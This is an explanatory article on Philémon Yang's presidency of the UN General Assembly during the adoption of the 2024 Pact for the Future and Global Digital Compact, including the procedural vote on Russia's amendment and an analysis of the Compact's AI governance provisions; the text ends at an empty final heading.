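# Philémon Yang, the 2024 Summit of the Future and the adoption of the Global Digital Compact

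## The Summit, its documents and the role of the Assembly's president

The Summit of the Future brought heads of state and government and other senior officials to United Nations headquarters in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024. At its start the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted the Pact for the Future, a political agreement of 56 "actions", with two annexes, the Global Digital Compact and the Declaration on Future Generations. The Compact deals with digital cooperation, and its fifth and last objective concerns AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and practices by which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Philémon Yang, a former prime minister of Cameroon, chaired the meeting as President of the General Assembly, an office he had taken up on 10 September.

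### Origins of the Summit

The Summit grew out of the UN's 75th anniversary. On 21 September 2020, the member states adopted a declaration (resolution 75/1) in which they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. He replied in 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*, which contained 90 proposals and recommendations, according to *UNGA Adopts Way Forward on Proposals for Our Common Agenda* from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). One was to hold a Summit of the Future. Another, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, was that governments should use the Summit to agree on a compact of shared principles for the digital world.

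The Assembly took up the report on 15 November 2021. According to UNU-CPR's *The Pact for the Future* (2026), a case study from the UN's own university, the Assembly asked its president in resolution 76/6 to start a process in which governments would consider the proposals. Presidents serve for one yearly session, so responsibility for the process changed each year. Yang, president of the 79th session, was the fourth to hold it.

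Member states set the Summit's rules on 8 September 2022 in the UN General Assembly's *Modalities for the Summit of the Future* (2022), or resolution 76/307. They fixed the dates and decided that the Summit would adopt a short document called "A Pact for the Future", "agreed in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations". The opening would start with the adoption, followed by speeches from the president, the Secretary-General and the youth representatives. Ambassadors had to finish negotiating before 22 September, as presidents and prime ministers were not supposed to bargain in the hall. Because a single holdout could block consensus, any unhappy government gained leverage as the date approached. The resolution has no clause on what should happen if a government blocked consensus.

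### The three documents

A year later the Assembly decided what the Pact would cover. Csaba Kőrösi, its president at the time, put forward the text, the UN General Assembly's *Scope of the Summit of the Future* (2023), and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 September 2023, according to IISD's *UNGA Decides on Elements for a Pact for the Future* (2023). The Pact was to have five chapters: sustainable development and its financing; international peace and security; science, technology and digital cooperation; youth and future generations; and global governance. Governments would negotiate a digital compact and a declaration on future generations separately, and annex each to the Pact "if intergovernmentally agreed".

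If the digital talks had collapsed, the Pact could have gone ahead without the Compact, its first annex. But the Compact had no resolution of its own, so a dispute over Security Council reform or development finance could delay it even if every government supported its paragraphs on AI. All three texts went to the Assembly as a single draft resolution, numbered A/79/L.2 in the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), and became resolution 79/1.

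Digital matters are a small part of the Pact's main text. In the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), six of the 56 actions are in the chapter on science, technology and digital cooperation, compared with 15 on peace and security and 19 on global governance. The Compact covers digital matters in more detail, with five objectives, from closing digital divides to AI governance, and a section on follow-up. The Declaration on Future Generations consists of principles, commitments and actions meant to bring the interests of people not yet born into present policy. The three texts contain 363 specific commitments, 261 of them for member states, according to the United Nations' *About the Pact*. Governments are to review the Compact in 2027 and the Pact in 2028.

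The Pact and its annexes are political commitments, not treaty law. *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), a guide published by the Swiss mission to the UN, explains that General Assembly resolutions do not bind member states, except for decisions on what each must pay towards the regular and peacekeeping budgets. Carrying out the recommendations is up to each government. An annex has no more force than the resolution it belongs to, so the Compact has the same standing as the Pact.

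A non-binding resolution can still lead to working institutions, because the Assembly can use it to instruct the UN Secretariat and the Assembly's own subsidiary bodies. Its wording can also affect later negotiations, since diplomats who cannot agree on a new sentence tend to fall back on "agreed language" from earlier resolutions. Ruder and colleagues note that this language carries more weight if the earlier resolution was adopted by consensus than if it went to a vote. Delegations therefore have good reason to contest a resolution's wording even when nobody can enforce it.

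### How governments negotiate such a text

Usually a member state writes and sponsors a draft resolution. For the Summit, the Assembly instead used a process in which its president appoints pairs of ambassadors, called co-facilitators, to lead each negotiation and draft the text. Each pair had to include one ambassador from a developed country and one from a developing country. Germany and Namibia led the work on the Pact, Sweden and Zambia on the Compact, and Jamaica and the Netherlands on the Declaration. Sweden had started on the Compact with Rwanda in October 2022, and Zambia replaced Rwanda a year later.

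Co-facilitators begin by consulting. For the Compact, they published a timetable in January 2023 and held eight thematic sessions between March and June, including one on AI and other emerging technologies. Guterres issued a policy brief with his suggestions in the same months. An issues paper followed in September 2023 and an outline of possible elements in February 2024. On 1 April 2024 Sweden and Zambia published the "zero draft", the first full text and the starting point for negotiation. Delegations then discussed it in a series of readings while the co-facilitators issued revisions, labelled Rev.1, Rev.2 and so on.

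The zero draft already proposed an international scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance, as Digital Watch reported when the text came out. The Assembly had not yet elected Yang, so he cannot have originated either proposal.

The negotiations are harder to trace because delegations hold them in informal meetings, some of which the UN does not record. Outsiders can read the successive drafts and the covering letters, but they can seldom tell who objected to which sentence. *Summary of the Summit of the Future and the SDG Moment* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) describes many difficult rounds behind closed doors and says the negotiations lasted 18 months. That period would include the 2023 consultations on the Summit's scope; IISD's *Pact for the Future* (2025) dates the consultations on the Pact itself from November 2023.

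Once agreement looks close, the co-facilitators place the draft under a silence procedure, in which it counts as agreed unless a state objects, or "breaks silence", before a deadline they set. This gives delegations time to get final approval from their capitals and lets governments accept the text without endorsing it aloud. However, one objection is enough to reopen the talks, and in the summer of 2024 states broke silence on all three texts.

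The last step is adoption by the Assembly, normally by consensus. In UN usage, that means adoption without a vote because no state asks for one. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, where every state present votes the same way, and it does not show that every state supports the text. A government with reservations can let the resolution pass and explain its position before or after adoption. It can also disassociate itself, declaring that it does not regard itself as part of the consensus on all or part of the text, though the resolution still stands.

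If the co-facilitators bring the membership to consensus, the president can submit the draft in his or her own name. If they fail, according to Ruder and colleagues, the Assembly adopts a procedural decision and sometimes asks for further consultations at a later session. The Pact reached the Assembly as a draft "submitted by the President of the General Assembly", dated 20 September 2024, but the six co-facilitators and the delegations they worked with had drafted it.

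### Yang and his office

Yang was born in 1947 in the North-West Region of Cameroon and trained as a magistrate. He became a vice-minister in 1975, served as minister of mines and energy from 1979 to 1984, and was then Cameroon's high commissioner (the Commonwealth title for an ambassador) in Canada for twenty years. After five years as a minister at the presidency, he served as prime minister from 2009 to 2019, according to the United Nations' *His Excellency Mr. Philemon Yang*. The Assembly elected him president by acclamation on 6 June 2024. The office rotates among five regional groups, each of which usually agrees on one candidate beforehand, and it was Africa's turn. He chose "Unity in diversity" as the motto of his session, with peace, sustainable development and human dignity as its aims.

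The post is more prominent than powerful. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, the president opens and closes plenary meetings, gives delegates the floor, rules on points of order, puts questions to the Assembly and announces its decisions. He or she may also propose a limit on speaking time or an adjournment. But the president remains "under the authority of the General Assembly" (rule 36) and does not vote (rule 37); another member of the president's national delegation votes instead. Similarly, a Cameroonian delegate, rather than Yang, spoke for Cameroon when the Assembly met on 22 September, according to the official UN summary of the meeting, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*.

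Other tasks come from individual resolutions. For the Summit, the Assembly asked its president to appoint the co-facilitators, to choose the youth speakers in consultation with member states, and to draw up a list of civil society groups, universities and companies that might attend, subject to states' objections. A president can also circulate texts, call in ambassadors and look for a compromise. Ruder and colleagues write that the president has "very little formal power" and depends on moral authority and the ability to bring people together. The most important step a president can take in such a process is probably to decide that a draft is ready and submit it. Even then, any member state can propose amendments or ask for a vote, and if most governments disliked the text, they would reject it.

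### What Yang took over from Dennis Francis

A president-elect has no functions until the session opens, so Yang had no authority over the talks from June to September 2024. That authority remained with Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, president of the 78th session. Sweden and Zambia were appointed for the Compact during Francis's year, which also covered nearly all of the drafting, including the zero drafts of all three texts and three rounds of revision on each. The dates below come from the United Nations list of letters and drafts and from IISD (2024), which described where the talks stood just before the handover.

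| Text | Co-facilitators | Zero draft | State of play in early September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact for the Future | Germany, Namibia | 26 January 2024 | Rev.3 sent out on 27 August; silence broken; talks continuing |
| Global Digital Compact | Sweden, Zambia | 1 April 2024 | Rev.3 under silence in July; silence broken; talks continuing |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Jamaica, Netherlands | 26 March 2024 | Final revised text of 9 September; several paragraphs without consensus |

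On 9 September, the day before he left office, Francis wrote to member states that the talks on the Pact were still going on and might affect the wording of several paragraphs of the Declaration. He would therefore pass the Declaration to Yang to be finalised before the Summit. The structure of the three documents, their main commitments and most of their wording were already in place. The disputed passages still had to be settled, as did the question of what to do if some states would not give way.

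Yang took the oath on 10 September. In his first speech as president, *PGA Remarks at the Opening of the 79th Session*, he listed seven mandates he meant to carry out, the last of which was implementing the Pact, "to be adopted soon". Three days later the co-facilitators circulated a fourth revision of the Pact and placed it under the silence procedure.

Even the Russian representative, who came to the Assembly on 22 September to contest the text, did not blame the two presidents, Francis and Yang. He said they had "inherited this problem" from their predecessors and had lacked the time to solve it. That is about right for Yang but generous to Francis, who was in office while governments wrote and revised almost everything in dispute.

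## The late objections and how the Pact was adopted

On 12 July 2024, ten weeks before the Summit, Sweden and Zambia sent governments the third revision of the Global Digital Compact and placed it under the silence procedure until 3 p.m. on 16 July. More than ten states and groups of states broke silence by objecting. Governments later did so once more on the Compact and at least twice on the Pact, and some still objected to the Pact three days before the Summit. Yang had to decide whether to put the text to the Assembly anyway.

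### The Compact

The objections to the third revision came from opposing camps. In a message to an internet governance mailing list that evening, Chris Disspain (2024) named the Group of 77 (G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries), India, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, a group of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and "EC and others". "EC" probably meant the European Union, which Surasky (2024) lists in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*. Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from leaks. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), campaigners complained on 19 July that the UN had not published the third revision, although it had published the earlier ones.

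Much of the dispute was about who should run the internet. Veni Markovski of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, listed some of the contested passages on 17 July. One described the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting open to companies, engineers and civil society as well as governments, as the main place to discuss internet governance. Another committed states to refrain from internet shutdowns. Lynch (2024) reported in *Who will control the internet?* that the G77 and China had proposed amendments in June that would give governments a "leading role". More than 30 engineers, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, warned Guterres in an open letter that the Compact could centralise control of the internet.

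Komaitis (2024), in *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact*, writes that China and the G77 mostly took the same position on the Compact, unlike on other parts of the Pact. The bloc was less united than this suggests, since Surasky heard of clashes inside it and India objected separately as well as through the G77.

The AI section, paragraphs 49 to 56, was also in dispute. Surasky lists it among the passages that governments reopened in July, and although his information was secondhand, other accounts agree with it. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet policy, reported in *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin from Germany's domain registry, DENIC, that the Western criticism covered the chapters on data governance, AI and follow-up, which proposed new institutions and processes. A diplomat told Lynch that delegations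 were fighting hard over the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. In a confidential paper, the United States had called any proposal for new panels, funds or mechanisms "premature" because several UN agencies already worked on AI. On this evidence, the resistance to new AI bodies came largely from Western governments, although Russia later became the Compact's most visible opponent.

Fiona Alexander (2024), who posted the fourth revision to the same mailing list, noted that it kept both the panel and the dialogue. That draft, dated 27 August, was under the silence procedure for only two days. According to DENIC's bulletin for August 2024, India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia broke silence, mainly over the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns.

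The co-facilitators had already weakened the text on shutdowns. The third revision required any restriction on access to meet the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. As DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) points out, the fourth revision replaced that list with a weaker requirement that restrictions follow national legislation and comply with international law. In the text of 6 September, the co-facilitators softened the shutdowns paragraph again and changed "abuse" to "exploitation" in another paragraph. Justin Fair (2024), a US State Department official, said these were the only two paragraphs they altered after the fourth revision. He added that the Compact was now with the new president and that most delegations did not want to reopen it. Neither change concerned AI, and the AI section seems to have been final by 27 August, two weeks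 before Yang took office.

States also clashed over cross-border data flows and military uses of technology, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The second revision had the phrase "non-military domain" in four passages about training and similar help. In the third, the phrase moved to the opening, where it limited the whole Compact, and it was still there on 6 September. The same limit applies to the Compact's promises on AI. Members of the mailing list asked what counted as military and whether a government could use the phrase to set its commitments aside.

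### The Pact

With the Compact nearly settled, attention in New York turned to the Pact. Governments had already broken silence on its third revision. On 13 September Yang circulated the fourth, with a covering letter from Namibia's ambassador, Neville Gertze, writing for himself and his German colleague. Delegations had until 5 p.m. on Monday 16 September to object. In his own short letter, Yang proposed no wording but thanked delegations for their flexibility and said he counted on their support.

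The co-facilitators then needed a fifth revision, but silence was broken again, this time by Pakistan on behalf of a "Like-Minded Group" of 16 states: Algeria, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Egypt, Eritrea, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Nicaragua, Pakistan, Russia, Sri Lanka, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Global Policy UN Watch's *Special Edition* (2024) lists the disputed passages as paragraphs 20, 78(b) and 80, none of which was about digital technology. Paragraph 20 concerned "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all countries share a duty but richer ones should do more. Many developed countries wanted to confine the principle to climate policy, while the group wanted it to cover sustainable development too. Paragraph 78(b) was about restructuring government debt, and paragraph 80 was about development and climate finance.

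Russia also had its own objections to more than 25 provisions of the Pact, which its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, sent to the lead negotiators in a letter on 19 September, according to Devex's *UNGA 79 special edition*. These provisions included calls for restraint in the use of nuclear weapons and in the application of AI in conflict. With Belarus, Eritrea, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela, Russia also opposed language on human rights, gender equality and the UN's work with civil society. Meeting Russia's objections would have meant rewriting much of the Pact, whereas Pakistan's three paragraphs left some room for a compromise on wording.

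The next day Yang submitted the text. In his letter of 20 September, he told ambassadors that he had met many member states over the previous few days, in informal consultations and one to one, and that the "overwhelming message" was support. He wrote that the three documents represented "the broadest support of Member States" and urged every state to join a consensus adoption. He did not write that governments had already reached consensus, although under resolution 76/307 they were supposed to have done so in advance. The objectors made use of this discrepancy two days later.

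### The morning of 22 September

The outcome was uncertain before the session. Guterres had three speeches ready, one for adoption, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Common Dreams (2024). The account below follows the official verbatim record, the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024).

Yang opened the meeting at 9.25 a.m. He said that no internationally agreed document was perfect, repeated his phrase about the broadest support, and urged all states to back adoption. He then gave the floor to Russia's representative, Mr Vershinin, to introduce an amendment.

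Vershinin first asked for negotiations to continue until the text suited everyone, and said he hoped Yang would have "the courage to offer us such a procedural solution". He argued that the Assembly had nothing to adopt because a number of delegations did not support the text. Delegations could work out the details while the Summit went ahead. Russia would put forward its amendment only if the Assembly proceeded with adoption.

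The UN General Assembly's *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024), numbered A/79/L.3, has six sponsors: Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. In the hall, Vershinin named only Belarus, Nicaragua and Russia. The amendment would have added one paragraph to the Pact. States would have reaffirmed that intergovernmental decisions drive the UN and that the organisation must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a rule already in Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. They would also have asked the Secretary-General to evaluate whether the UN and its funds and programmes kept to that rule, and whether they were duplicating one another's work, "in particular as a result of the adoption of this Pact". He would have had to report to the next yearly session with proposals.

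The first half would have changed little in law, but the second would have set up a review of the whole UN system. Objectors could have used that review against anything new in the Pact or its annexes, probably including the two AI bodies. The United States had also complained about duplication in July, but it did not side with Russia this time.

Yang did not take up the request for more talks. He gave the floor to Mr Makayat-Safouesse of the Republic of the Congo, who spoke on a point of order for the African Group. Makayat-Safouesse praised the co-facilitators, said the amendment would not help Africa achieve its aspirations, and proposed that the Assembly take no decision on it.

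Yang treated this as a no-action motion under rule 74 and read the rule aloud. It lets a representative move to adjourn debate on an item. Two more speakers may support the motion and two may oppose it, and the Assembly then votes immediately. The rule does not mention amendments, and Makayat-Safouesse had not cited it. But nobody challenged Yang's interpretation, and Venezuela's delegate relied on the same rule when he asked members to vote against the motion.

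Mexico and Cameroon spoke in favour of the motion. Mexico's delegate, Mr Hernández, said that nobody had raised the text of the amendment during the negotiations, so delegations had not been able to consider it properly. He added that Mexico would also have liked to propose amendments but thought the draft was the best result possible. Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, called the motion a "procedural manoeuvre" and said it showed the arrogance of certain Western states. Its delegate, Mr Pérez Ayestarán, said the amendment's sponsors had raised its substance during the talks and others had ignored it. He suggested asking the UN's lawyers what "agreed in advance" meant in resolution 76/307. Belarus asked members to consider the amendment on its merits. After these four speeches, the most allowed, Yang called the vote.

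| Position on the no-action motion | States | Members of Pakistan's group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 143 | Egypt, Libya, Zimbabwe |
| Against | 7: Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria | Iran, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria |
| Abstaining | 15: Algeria, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Laos, Malaysia, Maldives, Oman, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Thailand | Algeria, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Iraq, Pakistan, Sri Lanka |
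| No vote recorded | 28, including Argentina | Eritrea, Venezuela |

Of the 193 member states, 165 took part. Abstentions do not count towards the majority under the Assembly's rules, so the motion needed 76 of the 150 votes for or against and received 143. It would have passed by 143 to 50 even if all 15 abstainers and all 28 states without a recorded vote had opposed it.

The group of 16 split, with only three other members voting with Russia. Pakistan, which had broken silence for all of them, abstained. The African Group was almost united behind its own motion, but Sudan voted against it and Algeria abstained.

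After the Assembly had dealt with the amendment, a UN official read a statement on costs. He estimated that part of the Pact would cost $1.5 million to $1.8 million in 2025, but said the Secretariat could not yet estimate the cost of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue because governments had not decided how either would work. Yang reminded members to explain their positions in their national speeches or in a debate on 7 October. He then asked whether he could take it that the Assembly decided to adopt the draft. No state asked for a vote, and the Pact and its annexes became resolution 79/1.

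### If the motion had failed

The Assembly never voted on the amendment itself, although several accounts suggest that it did. DENIC's *Quarterly report 03/2024* (2024) says the amendment failed to win a majority, and an article from the Russian International Affairs Council presents the 143 votes as votes for the Pact.

Had the motion failed, members would have debated and voted on the amendment before turning to the Pact. Most of the 143 would probably have voted against the amendment, but less comfortably. Governments that care strongly about sovereignty would have had to oppose a paragraph restating the Charter, or abstain and make the result look closer. Mexico and others might also have revived their own amendments. The motion let members avoid all this by voting on a procedural question instead.

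Dialogue Initiatives' *An Uncertain Summit, Amidst an Uncertain Future for the UN* says the Pact would have been "dead on arrival" if the amendment had passed, which seems too strong. The Assembly could still have adopted the Pact with one more paragraph, though Western governments might then have been the ones to disassociate themselves from it.

### The complaint about the negotiations

Vershinin's main charge was that there had been "essentially no intergovernmental negotiations on the Pact". Taken literally, this is wrong, because delegations discussed successive drafts for months. Even Venezuela's delegate, who argued on Russia's side, complained of a "very long and complex negotiating process".

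His narrower claim is harder to dismiss. He said delegations had never sat at one table to negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph, and that the coordinators alone had decided what went in. The co-facilitators did control the drafting, and for the Compact they planned bilateral talks in early September after the silence procedure was broken a second time. Without records of the informal meetings, outsiders cannot check whether such a session ever took place. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, accepted the Pact but, like Russia, criticized the process as unsatisfactory.

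The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all objected to the Compact's third revision, and the later changes on internet shutdowns went against what Western governments and campaigners wanted. For the Compact at least, this evidence fits poorly with the claim that Western countries dictated the text.

Mexico and Venezuela contradicted each other less than they seemed to, because Mexico was referring to the amendment's text, dated 20 September, and Venezuela to its substance. The Daily Times' *UN pact inadequate for global disputes* reports that Akram, in a later speech for the 16 states, regretted that the Pact did not mention sovereign equality or non-interference. Some delegations had therefore probably asked for such language earlier, but that does not explain why the sponsors waited until two days before the Summit to submit a paragraph ordering a review of the UN.

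The objectors had a reasonable case on resolution 76/307, because governments had not, in any ordinary sense, agreed on the text by consensus in advance. Yang did not respond to Venezuela's suggestion to seek legal advice, and the Assembly settled the matter politically, by voting.

### Adopted by consensus

Vershinin had said beforehand that Russia would disassociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact if the amendment was not included in the Pact. He singled out the provisions on disarmament, the participation of non-governmental organisations in the UN's work and the UN human rights office. He did not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. He also insisted that the Pact created no new obligations by itself and that governments would have to negotiate any such obligations separately. This was broadly true of the two AI bodies, because the Assembly still had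 to decide their form and Russia would have a say in that.

Argentina disassociated itself too, and CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China* names it with Russia as standing apart from the Compact. President Javier Milei, a libertarian, told the Assembly on 24 September that the UN was imposing an ideological programme on its members, and he described its 2030 Agenda for development as socialist. He objected to international bureaucracy and state direction of the economy, whereas Russia wanted governments to have more control over the UN.

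China had belonged to Pakistan's group and abstained on the motion, but on 23 September its foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, welcomed the Compact and said China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for global digital governance. China could sympathise with a paragraph on non-interference and still see an advantage in a Compact that brought digital questions to the UN, where governments have the votes. Komaitis counts China among the few winners for that reason, although it did not get everything it asked for.

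The Pact was "adopted by consensus" in the UN's sense, because no state asked for a vote on it. Russia could have done so, but after losing by 143 to 7 it would only have confirmed how few governments were on its side. The word "unanimously" in DENIC's quarterly report is wrong, because at least two states had placed themselves outside the consensus. The 143 votes do not measure support for the Pact, still less for its AI section, on which the Assembly never voted separately.

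## What the Compact says on AI governance

The Compact addresses AI governance in its fifth objective (paragraphs 50 to 63). Four earlier passages also apply to AI, and one of them limits the scope of the whole document.

### The general provisions

In paragraph 3 of the Compact, governments recognise that emerging technologies create new risks, some of them "not yet fully known", and that people must keep oversight of the technology, but they name no specific danger. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 participants, including the United States, China and the European Union, had gone further and warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI, according to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

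Paragraph 4 contains the limit to "the non-military domain" that the co-facilitators had moved to the opening in July. The limit therefore also applies to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, although the paragraph on those two bodies does not repeat it.

In paragraph 8(i), one of the Compact's 13 principles, governments promise a responsible, transparent and "human-centric" approach to the life cycle of digital technologies, with effective human oversight. The paragraph lists eleven stages of that life cycle, from "pre-design" through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. It does not specify who should provide the oversight or whether that person must be able to stop a system.

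In paragraph 36(c), governments call on technology companies and developers to keep working on ways to counter the harms of AI-generated content, and to tell the public what they are doing. Examples include safeguards in model training, labels, certificates of origin and watermarks (signals embedded in a text or image that identify it as machine-made). The paragraph is part of a passage on information integrity, so its safeguards are aimed at harms such as hate speech and discrimination. Governments did not ask for similar safeguards against other harms, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

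### The fifth objective

In paragraph 50, governments recognise the need for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to AI governance, with full and equal representation of all countries. "Risk-based" usually means that stricter rules apply where a system could do more harm. The Compact does not define levels of risk, so each government can decide what the phrase requires.

The next four paragraphs are also general. Governments acknowledge existing efforts to make AI safe, and promise to take account of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and to govern AI in the public interest. They also recognise that the UN has "an important role to play".

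Paragraph 55 contains four aims:

- (a) to assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
- (b) to make countries' approaches to governance more compatible by sharing good practice;
- (c) to help countries, especially developing ones, to obtain, build, use and govern AI systems;
- (d) to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight".

The Scientific Panel serves the first aim, and the Global Dialogue mainly serves the second. Several paragraphs on capacity-building serve the third, but the fourth has no body or procedure of its own.

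Paragraphs 56 and 57 deal with the two new bodies. In paragraph 58, governments call on standards organisations to develop compatible AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. In paragraph 59, they promise to promote AI that protects linguistic and cultural diversity.

Paragraphs 60 to 63 are about helping poorer countries catch up in AI. Governments encourage partnerships for training and for access to open AI models, data and computing power (60). They will use existing UN channels to build skills and high-performance computing in developing countries (61), and promote cooperation on representative data sets and affordable computing (62). On funding, they stress private and philanthropic investment and ask the Secretary-General to propose "innovative voluntary financing options", but no government promises a specific sum (63).

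### The Panel and the Dialogue

Paragraph 56 consists of one sentence on each body. *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, a page from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reproduces the paragraph with the official numbering.

Under paragraph 56(a), the Scientific Panel will be an independent, multidisciplinary body within the UN with "balanced geographic representation". It is meant to promote scientific understanding through evidence-based assessments of AI's impact, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing research networks. Governments did not settle how many members it would have, who would choose them and for how long, how often and to whom it would report, who would fund it, or whether it could recommend policies.

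The Global Dialogue, under paragraph 56(b), will also be within the UN and involve "Governments and all relevant stakeholders". It will take place "in the margins" of existing UN conferences that many delegates already attend, which probably made it easier to accept for governments that did not want another summit. The text does not set an agenda or timetable for the Dialogue, or indicate whether it should produce a declaration. It also does not connect the Dialogue to the Panel, so the two could in principle have worked without reference to each other.

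In paragraph 57, member states leave these questions to a later negotiation and ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators during the 79th session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-facilitators are to identify the "terms of reference and modalities" (the tasks and working arrangements) of both bodies "through an intergovernmental process" and consultations with other stakeholders. The Assembly then has to adopt the result. Governments therefore make the decisions, with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. Natorski finds the same division in most international work on AI, where organisers consult widely while states set the agenda and negotiate the commitments.

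The later negotiation had much to settle. In May 2025, Morse, Trager and Lall's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* was still suggesting a possible design for the Panel, using lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change. Sixteen months after the Compact's adoption, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed priorities and a roadmap for the Dialogue.

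### How much the provisions require

The promise to create the Panel is among the strongest provisions on AI, though governments only "commit to" establish it, whereas they "decide to convene" a review of the Compact in 2027. The Panel needed a second resolution before it could exist. A government that disliked the idea could still slow the talks or argue for a weak mandate, but blocking the Panel entirely would have meant breaking a public promise.

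The Compact's requests to named officials are more precise. Paragraph 57 gives the president of the General Assembly one task, appointing ambassadors from specified kinds of countries, and sets the 79th session as the deadline. Since the president works under the Assembly's authority, Yang could choose the ambassadors but could not properly refuse to appoint any. Paragraph 63 sets the same deadline for the Secretary-General, but he only has to submit options, which nobody is required to fund.

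The Compact's calls on companies require much less. A developer that ignores paragraph 36(c) breaks no rule and is accountable to nobody under the Compact. The paragraph calls on companies to "continue" developing solutions, so a company can also count its existing work towards meeting the call.

The general commitments are weaker still. In paragraph 53, governments say they "will govern artificial intelligence in the public interest", but almost any national policy could fit that description. They add in paragraph 64 that they will implement the Compact while respecting national policies and priorities. The Compact therefore places firmer demands on UN officials than on the companies and governments that build and regulate AI.

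### What changed between the drafts

Digital Watch published the full zero draft and the first revision, which makes it possible to compare both with the adopted text.

| Subject | Zero draft, April 2024 | First revision, May 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the objective | Emerging technologies, including AI | Emerging technologies, including AI | AI only |
| Panel's output | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | Reports at no stated interval | Assessments; no mention of reports |
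| Panel's technical work | Common assessment methods, definitions and taxonomies | The same, plus measures to reduce risks | None listed |
| Meeting on AI governance | Annual dialogue of outside experts and government AI safety institutes | Annual "contact group" of government experts | Dialogue of governments and all relevant stakeholders; no interval |
| UNESCO recommendation | Governments will "adhere to" it | Governments will respect it as a voluntary instrument | Governments will take it into account |
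| UN's role | "Central" | "Vital" | "Important" |
| Money | Global fund of $100 million in 2025 | Global fund of $100 million in 2025 | Secretary-General to propose voluntary options |

Many of the cuts came in two steps over the summer. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) lists those of 26 June, when the co-facilitators removed the Panel's work on methods and definitions, dropped the $100 million figure and replaced "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding". Almost any informative report can promote understanding, so the Panel would no longer have to establish what experts agree on.

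The second step took only fifteen days. The June draft still included annual reports from the Panel, an annual dialogue and a global fund with no amount specified. It also aimed to support interoperable "norms, safety standards as well as risk management". The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, dropped all of this and aimed instead to share best practices and promote common understanding. The drafts do not show who asked for each cut, but the cuts fit the American complaint that new mechanisms were premature. Aishwarya Narayanan's *Charting a New Era in Digital Governance?* (2025), a brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes strong resistance from developed countries to new and overlapping structures.

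The link between the two bodies also weakened during drafting. In a June draft, the Panel's reports "would" inform the Dialogue, and in a July draft, its work "could" do so. The adopted text omits both statements.

Some revisions added or strengthened provisions. The first added the effects of AI on jobs, and the second added the aim of human oversight that became paragraph 55(d). Access to open models and computing power became more prominent. The July draft invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options, but the adopted text requests that he do so and asks him to consider a proposed Global Fund on AI. Developing countries seem to have recovered part of what they had lost on financing.

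The zero draft had no general military limit. It mentioned "non-military" AI only in connection with the safety standards that the dialogue would promote.

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, traces both bodies to a September 2024 report by the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Both were already in the zero draft five months earlier, so the advisory body's report cannot fully explain their origin.

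### What is missing

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, examines five processes on which such agreements rely: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verifying compliance and giving parties reasons to comply. The Compact addresses scientific consensus through the Panel, but with the weaker aim of "understanding". On standards, governments only call on other organisations to cooperate. The AI objective contains no arrangements for the other three processes.

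The Compact places no binding duties on developers and does not commit governments to prohibiting any use of AI. It sets no threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training, above which the most capable models would face extra requirements. It gives inspectors no right to examine models or laboratories, and it does not cover military AI.

Sweden and Zambia had not proposed any of these measures in April, though the zero draft had left room for a broader treatment of military uses. Negotiators weakened a system that was advisory, not regulatory, from the start. The biggest loss for safety was probably the early warning function, which would have given the Panel an explicit reason to alert governments between its regular reports.

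### Criticism and defence

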